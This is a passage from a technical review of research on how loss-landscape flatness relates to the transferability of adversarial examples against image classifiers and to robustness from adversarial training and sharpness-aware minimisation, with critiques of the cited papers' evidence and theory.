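One experiment does compare individual examples. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, gave each attacked input a score for its sensitivity to weight noise:

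$$T(x')=\mathbb E_v\,\big\|f_{\theta+v}(x')-f_\theta(x')\big\|,$$

where $f$ here stands for the model's list of logits. They estimated it from ten noise draws. For 100 adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50, they compared the score with how much each attack changed the correct label's logit on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The Pearson correlation was −0.64 and the rank correlation −0.68, so the less sensitive examples had more effect on the target.

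This is close to the test we want, but the outcome is transfer instead of survival. Chen, Feng and colleagues also didn't control for the margin, and a change in a logit isn't the same as a successful attack. Their noise was very large, at 0.05 per weight, five times the random change that badly damaged Sun and colleagues' ImageNet classifier. If the noise ruins the network, its noisy outputs hardly depend on the image, and the score mostly measures how large the original logits were.

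The relation also disappears when we compare attack methods. Their results for nine attacks on the same surrogate give a rank correlation between the average score and success on VGG-16 of about −0.05 at a noise level of 0.001, and −0.13 at 0.1. For example, PGN, which searches for flat regions in the input, succeeded more often than VMI (80.2% versus 56.5%), but its examples were more sensitive to noise at the lower level (0.224 versus 0.190). Chen, Feng and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to too few noise draws.

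They also propose an attack, adversarial weight tuning, that changes the surrogate while building the adversarial example. Each step has two parts:

1. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the true-label loss on the clean and attacked images, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights so that this loss falls. This is a SAM update.
2. Attack the updated surrogate, averaging pixel gradients over 20 random points near the current image.

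With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16/255, this attack fooled a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) 59.0% of the time, compared with 49.2% for PGN. With an Inception v3 surrogate, it did only about as well as the best earlier method (39.2% compared with 38.2%).

The SAM update is meant to flatten the loss, but it also trains the surrogate to classify the attacked image correctly. The attack must keep fooling a model that is being trained against it. This could well produce a larger margin on the original surrogate, and it exposes the attack to a series of different models. Either effect could improve transfer even if flatness does not.

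Their theoretical argument for flatness is weak. It starts from the claim that a small change in the input can have the same effect as any small change in the weights. The proof shows only that both changes leave the output close to where it was, which is also true if the input doesn't change at all. They also report a correlation of 0.93 across images between the lengths of the weight gradient and the pixel gradient. But both gradients shrink when the model is confident in the label, so differences in confidence alone could produce much of this correlation.

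### Attacks that depend on few weights

The finding in *RaPA* that attacks rely on a small subset of the surrogate's weights comes from a score for each weight, calculated separately for each adversarial example:

$$I(\theta_j)=\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta_j^2}\,\theta_j^2.$$

Each weight's score is the curvature of the attack loss multiplied by the weight's squared size, much as relative sharpness is computed for a whole layer. Existing targeted attacks succeeded about 98% of the time on the intact ResNet-50 surrogate. Deleting the 0.5% of weights with the highest scores reduced this to between 16% and 51%, while deleting the 0.5% with the lowest scores changed almost nothing.

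This does test survival, although the weight change is a targeted deletion, not random noise. Success after the deletion also seems to be related to transfer. Across eight attacks, including the paper's own, the reported figures give a rank correlation of 0.74 between success after the deletion and average success on five transformers and CLIP. The main exception is an attack that renders the image on three-dimensional objects, which had the second-lowest success after the deletion (19.9%) but the third-highest on the target models (24.8%). This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only eight attacks and they may have had different margins.

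The RaPA attack itself deletes weights at random. At every step, it makes five thinned copies of the surrogate and averages their pixel gradients. For a ResNet-50, each weight in the linear and normalisation layers has a 5% chance of deletion. With deletion probability $p$, the paper approximates the average attack loss as

$$\mathbb E\left[\ell\right]\approx\ell(\theta)+\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta_j^2}\,\theta_j^2.$$

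The deletions also multiply every weight by $1-p$ on average, so the first term should strictly be the loss at these smaller weights. The second term is the average sharpness under noise proportional to each weight, with a standard deviation of 22% of the weight at $p=0.05$. The formula therefore suggests that RaPA works by finding attacked inputs where the loss is flat in the weights.

RaPA transferred considerably better than earlier attacks. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 succeeded against the transformers and CLIP 45.0% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. With examples made on a DenseNet-121, the success rates were 40.3% and 22.8%.

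But the sharpness penalty can't explain the ResNet result. The attacks in these experiments are designed to raise the attacker's logit instead of lowering cross-entropy. In a ResNet, this logit is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, because ReLUs and pooling add no curvature. Its second derivative with respect to that weight is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes the penalty zero too. The improvement must come from something the formula leaves out, such as deletions large enough to switch ReLUs on or off, or the variety of the thinned networks.

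The results for different layers also suggest that variety helps the attack. Deleting weights only in the normalisation layers gave an average success rate of 72.1% over 16 targets, almost the same as the best combination (72.4%), while deleting only convolution weights gave 65.1%. Each scale in a normalisation layer controls a whole channel, so deleting it removes one of the network's features, and the attack can no longer depend on that feature.

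### Flatness in the input

Most attacks that aim for flatness look for a loss that is flat in the input and keep the surrogate's weights fixed. Their results are indirect evidence about weight-space sharpness, since a loss that is flat in the input can still be sharp in the weights.

PGN, short for "penalizing gradient norm", comes from Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. It maximises the true-label loss minus a penalty on its slope:

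$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)\|.$$

The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, so PGN approximates it by combining two ordinary gradients, one at a random point near the image and one a short step downhill from there. It averages the result over 20 random points.

PGN attacks built on Inception v3, with changes limited to 16/255, fooled Inception v4 90.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the momentum attack, a standard method that averages gradients over successive steps. Across six targets, PGN outperformed the momentum attack by an average of 39 percentage points. The penalty probably accounts for only a small part of this, because adding it to the momentum attack without averaging over 20 random points raised success by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The random points also come from a neighbourhood three times as wide as the largest change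 the attack may make, so PGN targets something much broader than local flatness. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness with transfer.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) measured how flatness relates to transfer across nine attacks. For each attack, they built adversarial examples from 100 images and sampled the loss at 100 points around each example. They calculated the standard deviation of the loss and its average slope away from the example. Both were lower for attacks that transferred better. The reported rank correlations between standard deviation and transfer are −0.92 for a ResNet-50 surrogate and −1 for Inception v3, but their table of results gives −0.88 and −0.95. For slope, the correlations are −0.90 and −0.87.

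These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from nine averages, one per attack, so they don't show that the flatter examples from a given attack transfer better. The attacks also differ in how they use momentum and how many neighbouring points they sample, and newer attacks tend to produce flatter examples and succeed more often. On the ResNet-50, the standard deviation varied by less than 4% between the flattest and sharpest attacks, while transfer rates ranged from 58% to 94%.

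Some pairs of attacks don't fit the pattern. RAP, which maximises the lowest loss near the attacked image, had an average slope of 0.065 and transferred 79.6% of the time. VNI had a slope of 0.318, almost five times as steep, but transferred 83.9% of the time. The attack that Qiu and colleagues propose was about as flat as RAP, at 0.063, but transferred 94.0% of the time.

### Flat and close to every model's optimum

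Attackers who have several surrogates can look for an input that works on all of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ask when such an input will also work on a new model. For each model $i$, let $p_i$ be the input nearest to $x'$ at which the attack loss $\ell_i$ has a minimum, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there with respect to the pixels. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so the average attack loss is approximately

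$$\mathbb E_i\left[\ell_i(p_i)+\tfrac12\,(x'-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x'-p_i)\right].$$

The attack should therefore do well if the loss is flat around each model's optimum and the attacked input is close to all of these optima. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call such an input a common weakness. To separate the two properties, they bound the quadratic term without its factor of one half:

$$\mathbb E\left[(x'-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x'-p_i)\right]\le\mathbb E\left[\|H_i\|_F\right]\,\mathbb E\left[\|x'-p_i\|^2\right],$$

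where $\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$. This step assumes that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across models. Suppose instead that one model has sharpness 1 and squared distance 1, while another has 9 and 9. The average of the products is then 41, but the product of the averages is only 25, so the bound fails.

The assumption that the gradient is zero is also doubtful for untargeted attacks, because the true-label loss can still be steep where these attacks stop.

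Their experiments are more useful because they test the two properties separately. One attack optimizes for flatness with a version of SAM applied to the input. Another makes the surrogates' gradients point in similar directions, which should bring the attacked input closer to all the surrogates' optima. They used six surrogates, including two adversarially trained ones. On an Inception-ResNet protected by a denoiser, the ordinary momentum attack succeeded 76.2% of the time, the flatness version 87.9% and the gradient-alignment version 95.6%. Combining both also gave 95.6%, so flatness added nothing to gradient alignment on this target.

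Flatness helped more consistently than gradient alignment. It raised success whether or not the target resembled a surrogate, while alignment helped most when a similar surrogate was available. For example, alignment raised success against ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points.

### A theorem on flat attacks and varied surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, provide some of the missing theory. They treat the surrogates as a sample from one distribution of models and the target as a draw from another. In words, their theorem is

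$$\text{risk on targets}\;\le\;\text{loss on the surrogates}+\text{sharpness penalty}+\text{surrogate–target difference}.$$

The risk is the average attack loss over the distribution of target models, so the bound doesn't guarantee success against any particular target. Sharpness is again measured with respect to the input. For each surrogate model, the attack derived from the theorem shifts the attacked image in a direction that weakens the attack on that model.

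The first two terms build on PAC-Bayes theory, which usually bounds a model's error on new data from its error on a training sample. Here the attacked input takes the place of the model, and the surrogates take the place of the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ sampled surrogates, the standard PAC-Bayes theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average exceeds the average on the sample by at most

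$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}},$$

where KL measures how far the final choice of attack has moved from a distribution fixed before seeing the surrogates. Even if KL is zero, with four surrogates and $\delta=0.05$ this allowance is 0.85, so the guarantee says almost nothing. With 100 surrogates, it falls to 0.20. The theorem is therefore better at identifying what might matter than at predicting how often a real attack will transfer.

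The third term is needed because targets and surrogates come from different distributions. If every surrogate is a ResNet and the target is a transformer, a very flat attack may still fail. To compare different architectures, Zheng and colleagues assume that a single parameter space can represent all of them. An ordinary measure of the difference between two distributions could then reach its maximum just because ResNets and transformers occupy different parts of that space. The researchers instead use a measure that includes only differences that affect the attack, so two architectures count as similar if the same inputs fool them.

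An attacker can't calculate this term without knowing the targets. The practical advice is to use surrogates with different weaknesses and find an input where the loss is low and flat for all of them. In the experiments, flatness and surrogate variety each contributed to transfer. But the actual risk may not fall with the bound as the loss gets flatter, because the bound may be far above it.

### When flatness is deceptive

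A loss can be flat because the attack has failed. Suppose the true-label loss is between 0.10 and 0.12 everywhere around one input, and between 5 and 8 everywhere around another. The first region is much flatter, but the model is right everywhere in it and wrong everywhere in the second. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) therefore warns that an attack must preserve a high loss as well as seek flatness. Gubri and colleagues make the related point that the flattest possible loss has no gradient, which would leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

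Sampling can also make a region look flatter than it is. Qiu and colleagues found that, as an attack progressed, the losses at random points around the image became similar. When they moved each point slightly towards lower loss, the losses varied much more. Random points can miss the directions in which an attack is fragile, just as random weight noise rarely produces the worst weight change.

Their attack is supposed to deal with this by maximising the average loss at the shifted points minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of those losses. But they set $\lambda$ to the step size divided by the number of steps, about 0.0006. With standard deviations below 1, the penalty on spread is negligible, so the attack effectively only raises the loss at points chosen to have a low loss. That makes the attack stronger throughout the neighbourhood, and the flatness may be a side effect.

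### Is it flatness, margin or variety?

None of these papers compares attacks with equal margins. They report success rates on the surrogate, which are often too close to 100% to show differences in margin. Where the rates are lower, they suggest that some attacks were stronger than others. In the experiments on adversarial weight tuning, the basic momentum attack fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate only 79.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for PGN and 96.4% for weight tuning. Part of the momentum attack's poor transfer therefore had nothing to do with sharpness. The comparison between PGN and weight tuning is fairer, but their margins could still differ despite similar success rates.

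Variety in the surrogate explains the results better than flatness in the weights does. LGV's individual networks were flatter without being better surrogates, and a fixed noise draw didn't help, but switching between networks helped a lot. Weight tuning and RaPA also change the surrogate throughout the attack. An example that has to work on many networks will probably be flat in the weights, since their weights differ, but it will also depend less on features peculiar to one network. Only this reduced dependence clearly matters for a target with a different architecture.

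The case for flatness itself is stronger in the input, because of how PGN's penalty works. With two classes, the slope of the true-label loss is

$$\|\nabla_xL\|=(1-p_y)\,\|\nabla_xm\|,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $m$ is the attack's margin. Once the attack succeeds confidently, $1-p_y$ is almost 1, so greater confidence can't reduce the slope any further. To lower the penalty without weakening the attack, PGN has to find an input where the margin is less sensitive to the pixels. It therefore favours a large margin relative to its sensitivity, which is the same kind of ratio that predicted survival under weight noise in the two-class example.

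In a direct test of the penalty, a simple iterative attack succeeded on the surrogate, Inception v3, 100% of the time both with and without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the transfer success rate from 27.8% to 39.2% on Inception v4, and from 38.1% to 47.0% on a ResNet-101. Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because the version with the penalty also computes its gradients at a new random point near the image in every step, which may account for some of the gain.

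## Does making a model flatter in weight space stop attacks?

A loss that is flat in the weights should help an adversarial example survive noise in the parameters. Defenders also train models to be flat in the weights, and several of these models are harder to attack. Both claims can be true because they concern different losses, inputs and comparisons.

### The robust loss and the attack loss

Defenders want a flat robust loss, which is the true-label loss after a new attack on whatever weights are in use.

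| | Claim about robustness | Claim about durability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | True-label loss | Loss on the attacker's label |
| Inputs | Many images, attacked again after each weight change | One finished adversarial example, held fixed |
| Comparison | Between models | Between adversarial examples on one model |
| Expected benefit of low sharpness | Fewer attacks succeed on new images | The example keeps working on noisy copies of the model |

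A short inequality connects the two. Let $R(\theta)$ be the robust loss of one image, and let $x'$ be the strongest attack on it at the original weights. After a weight change $v$, an attacker can always reuse $x'$, so the new robust loss is at least the true-label loss at $x'$. Therefore

$$R(\theta+v)-R(\theta)\ \ge\ L(\theta+v,x',y)-L(\theta,x',y).$$

A flat robust loss limits how far the true-label loss at the old adversarial example can rise, and so how much stronger the old attack can become. But it doesn't limit how far that loss can fall, and an untargeted attack stops working when the loss falls far enough. For example, the loss at the old example could drop from 3 to 0.1 while a new example keeps the robust loss at 3.

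A more robust model can even have attacks that survive parameter noise more often. Suppose attacks fool model A on 60 of 100 images, and each adversarial example survives 70% of noise draws. Attacks fool model B on only 45 images, but each example survives 95% of draws. On noisy copies of the models, the same examples fool A on an average of 42 images and B on about 43.

A flat robust loss does not guarantee that attacks fail, because the loss can also have little curvature where the model is confidently wrong. Flatness can indicate robustness only if the robust loss is also low.

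### What AWP achieved

The best-known attempt to flatten the robust loss is AWP, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. It trains a model to resist the worst small change to its weights as well as attacks on its inputs. Wu and colleagues developed it to deal with robust overfitting, where robustness keeps improving on the training images but gets worse on new ones.

After 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 resisted attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. With standard training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images is always below 10 points. The ResNet-18's test robustness had peaked at epoch 103. Plots of its loss on adversarial examples along random weight directions were flat before the peak and became sharper afterwards.

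Four other versions of adversarial training had flatter robust losses than the ordinary one and smaller gaps between training and test robustness. The flattest model came from early stopping, which uses the weights from around the peak in test robustness, but it was not the most robust. It resisted attacks on only about 60% of training images. A flat model with a small gap can still have low test robustness if its training robustness is low.

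The table gives the percentage of test images on which models trained with and without AWP resisted a 20-step PGD attack limited to 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. "Best" is the most robust model saved at any point in training, and "last" is the final one. (The best CIFAR-10 results come from a separate experiment with a smaller weight perturbation.)

| Dataset | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | Last, without AWP | Last, with AWP |
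|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 30.3 |

AWP helped most at the end of training, when it prevented most of the overfitting. Its gains were smaller against AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. On larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five methods, AWP raised accuracy under this test by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, accuracy under attack rose from 53.1% to 56.2%. That model classified 85.4% of clean images correctly, and attacks still succeeded on about a third of those.

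Flatter models weren't always more robust. Among the AWP models, the flattest had the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but its weight perturbation was so large that both fell. Wu and colleagues also tried random weight perturbations. To flatten the model about as much as AWP did, these had to be as large as each layer's own weights, or 200 times larger than the AWP perturbation. Despite similar flatness, the randomly perturbed model was much less robust because it could no longer fit the attacked training images.

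Their theoretical argument for AWP uses a PAC-Bayes bound. For noise of standard deviation $s$ in the weights and $n$ training images, the average robust error on new data is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\text{training robust error}+\text{average sharpness}+4\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|^2/(2s^2)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

AWP reduces worst-case sharpness, which is at least as large as average sharpness. But the bound is too loose to explain the results. An error rate can't exceed 1, yet with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound's last term is about 42 even if the noise has the same norm as the whole weight vector, and smaller noise makes the term larger.

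### Flatness across training methods

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots, while Stutz and colleagues quantified it with the two measures described earlier, both of which involve attacking the images again using the perturbed weights. Stutz's group trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs each, with many kinds of adversarial training and regularisation, and tested them against attacks limited to 8/255.

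Across all the models, average-case sharpness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with the robust loss. The Pearson correlation for worst-case sharpness was only 0.54. Sharpness also rose with the robust loss as a model began to overfit. The table shows some of the methods. Robust error is the percentage of images the model misclassifies under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Robust error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust error with early stopping |
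|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0 |
| SiLU units instead of ReLUs | 60.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9 |

Sharpness correlates less strongly with robust error than with robust loss. Across the 19 methods summarised, its rank correlation with robust error is about 0.72 for both measures of sharpness. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, gave the lowest average-case sharpness, but attacks succeeded more often on its model than on the AWP model. The SiLU model had higher average-case sharpness than the ordinary model but was slightly more robust.

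Confidence could account for part of the correlation between sharpness and robust loss. Suppose an attack on a two-class model gives the wrong label a lead of 2, and a weight change increases the lead to 3. The true-label loss rises by 0.92. If we multiply the last layer by 5, the leads become 10 and 15 and the loss rises by 5, although no predicted label has changed. So among images on which attacks succeed, a more confident model has a higher and sharper robust loss. This would explain why label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain, nearly halved average-case sharpness but reduced robust error by only 1.6 percentage points.

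Early stopping cuts AWP's advantage from 8.5 points to 1.0. Much of the relation between flatness and robustness in these experiments therefore reflects a relation between flatness and overfitting. That is useful for training, but it doesn't mean that flatness protects a model that hasn't overfitted.

Stutz and colleagues don't expect flatness of the clean loss to track robustness, and they found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Rescaling one network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness.

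### Adversarial training can also sharpen the loss

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied a linear classifier with weights $w$ and labels $y=\pm1$. The idea of their proof is as follows:

1. The strongest attack of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ moves the input directly against the correct label and lowers its score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. The robust loss is therefore $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|})$.
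2. The clean score is linear in the weights, but $\epsilon\|w\|$ is curved. Its curvature is zero along $w$ and $\epsilon/\|w\|$ in every perpendicular direction.
3. Yamada and colleagues assume that training has reduced the gradient to zero at every single example. The Hessian then has eigenvalues of $\epsilon/(2\|w\|)$ and one eigenvalue of zero.
4. If the weight norms are equal, training with a larger $\epsilon$ therefore gives a sharper loss.

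The assumption in step 3 is extremely restrictive. The gradient can vanish at an example only if $yx=\epsilon w/\|w\|$, so all examples of a class would have to be identical and lie exactly $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary. Every attack would then move its example onto the boundary, where the model does no better than chance. But in the paper's experiment, which separated handwritten zeros from ones, the model classified over 99% of images correctly at every attack strength up to a Euclidean length of 1.

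Without the assumption, the Hessian for one example is

$$H=p\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right)+p(1-p)\,aa^\top,\qquad a=yx-\epsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the wrong label after the attack. A larger $\epsilon$ can raise the curvature by pushing inputs closer to the boundary, which increases $p$. This is probably a better explanation of the experiment, in which the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with $\epsilon$. They also grew when the attack limited the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean length. In that case the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which has no curvature except where a weight is zero, so the mechanism in step 2 can't be responsible. Training on random input noise of the same size had almost no effect on sharpness.

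Yamada and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 models with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 16/255 and tested each one against attacks of the same strength used to train it. The loss became sharper as $\epsilon$ grew, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between training and test accuracy increased from 5.1 to 22.0 points. But the model with $\epsilon=0$ had the flattest loss and the smallest gap because it faced no attack, and it would presumably do very badly against attacks of 8/255.

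The results of Yamada and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues. Increasing $\epsilon$ changes the loss being measured and tends to make it sharper, but when $\epsilon$ is the same for all models, those with a flatter robust loss tend to be more robust. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites Stutz and colleagues for the claim that adversarially robust models have lower curvature in weight space. This overstates their result, because they found the correlation among models that were nearly all adversarially trained, and it doesn't hold for the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

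### How sharpness changes during training

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows that sharpness also depends on the step size. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $|1-\eta\lambda|$, so training is unstable when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for $\eta=0.01$. In standard training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue usually rises to about this limit and stays near it, which is called the edge of stability.

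Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step and a squared-error loss. With adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down to well below $2/\eta$. The same happened with other attack methods. When they replaced the attacks with small random changes to the images, sharpness behaved as in standard training, so changing the inputs at every step doesn't by itself explain the decline.

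They explain the decline with a model that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and should output zero. For small outputs, its loss without an attack is $(xy)^2/2$. Every point with $xy=0$ is a minimum, and training can settle at $x=0$ with a large $y$, where the sharpness is $y^2$, close to $2/\eta$. If an attacker can shift $x$ by up to $c$, the output at that point becomes $cy$, so it is no longer a minimum. The attack therefore removes the sharp minima where standard training would have stopped, and the only ones left have $y=0$, with a sharpness of $(|x|+c)^2$. Feng and Paudice prove that, for small step sizes, training ends at one of these with a small $x$.

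They also prove a result that limits the claim of Yamada and colleagues. If a linear classifier can separate the data even under attack, gradient descent with any constant step size makes the weights grow without limit and drives the robust loss to zero. The probability $p$ in the Hessian then goes to zero too, and so does the curvature, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. (Their proof is for attacks that limit the change to each input coordinate, so it ignores points where a weight is exactly zero.)

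The step size may also help explain why Wu and colleagues saw sharpness increase late in training. They cut the step size tenfold at epoch 100, just before the loss started to sharpen. That cut would raise the limit $2/\eta$ from 20 to 200. The comparison is rough because their optimiser used momentum and small batches.

Feng and Paudice hold the attacked inputs fixed when they compute the Hessian, because the computation would otherwise be impractical. By the inequality above, this can underestimate the sharpness of the robust loss. Their measure is closer to sharpness at a finished adversarial example, but it uses the true-label loss and averages over the whole training set.

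*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) compares central training with decentralised training, in which several machines each train their own copy of the model and exchange updates. Under fairly mild attacks, limited to 3/255, the decentralised models tended to be flatter.

### Too much resistance to weight changes

Training a model to resist large weight changes can make it less robust to attacks. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 models using AWP, with perturbations from one-eighth to eight times the standard size. Small perturbations improved the best robustness against 20-step PGD, but large ones reduced it considerably. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so resisting large changes in its weights leaves it less able to resist attacks on its inputs.

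They also varied which attacked training images the weight perturbation should target. Targeting only images with a low loss prevented robust overfitting, while targeting those with a high loss didn't and made the model less robust. Their method therefore excludes images whose loss is above a threshold (1.7 for CIFAR-10). Robustness on CIFAR-10 was 52.3% with ordinary adversarial training, 55.5% with AWP and 58.6% with the new method.

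The new method's advantage over AWP depends on the attack. On a larger network with ordinary adversarial training, it beat AWP by 4.4 points against 100-step PGD, but by only 0.8 against an attack that optimises the margin instead of cross-entropy. Some of the gain may therefore come from making cross-entropy harder for the attacker to maximise, rather than from real robustness. With TRADES, however, the advantage was larger against the margin attack (2.2 points) than against PGD (1.3).

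*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of AWP to pruning. Some pruning methods give every weight an importance score and delete the weights with the lowest scores. S2AP perturbs these scores to find a choice of weights whose robust loss is less sensitive to small changes in the scores. It then fine-tunes the remaining weights with AWP. On ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, S2AP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but with one of the two pruning methods, most of these gains were smaller than the standard deviation. Some of the improvement could also come from the AWP fine-tuning rather than from flatness in the scores.

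### SAM without adversarial training

SAM flattens the ordinary loss without training on attacked images, so it tests more directly whether flatness alone gives robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) that SAM helps against weak attacks. The table gives their accuracy figures, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

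| Training | Clean images | PGD, 1/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean length 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

The PGD attack here is only an eighth as strong as the usual 8/255, so SAM's advantage doesn't show that it gives useful protection at the usual strength. (The figures also contain an inconsistency. For SAM with $\rho=0.3$, one table gives an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.8% and another gives 57.8%.)

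On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues highlight an increase in accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). But the 3.4% is for a model trained with the Adam optimiser, and plain stochastic gradient descent reached 11.4%. Very mild adversarial training, at 1/255, reached 58.6%, although it lowered clean accuracy from 76.5% to 72.1%. SAM kept or improved clean accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only when clean accuracy matters more than robustness.

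They also fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive. SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

To explain these gains, they analyse a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones, each of which leans towards the correct label by a small amount $\eta$. An attacker can reverse the weak features but not the reliable one. Adversarial training with attacks of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, while SAM with a small radius $\rho$ multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$. For $\eta=0.2$, adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.1$ doubles the relative weight, but SAM with $\rho=0.1$ increases it by only about 0.7%. In this analysis, SAM should therefore help, but much less than adversarial training.

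Flatness may not be why SAM helps, though. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that regularisation, including SAM, often leads to sharper minima, which can coincide with better generalisation and robustness. In its experiments on simple classification problems, a tighter decision boundary could increase sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly.

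To test whether flatness itself causes robustness, an experiment would have to change flatness without changing anything else that matters. Opazo shows that penalising the simplified form of relative sharpness doesn't do this, because the penalty's effect on training depends on a shift in the last-layer weights that doesn't change predictions. In 45 paired tests, he compared models that made identical predictions but had different last-layer weights. After one training step with the penalty, their predictions differed. The predictions stayed aligned when he subtracted the average class vector from the weights before computing the penalty.
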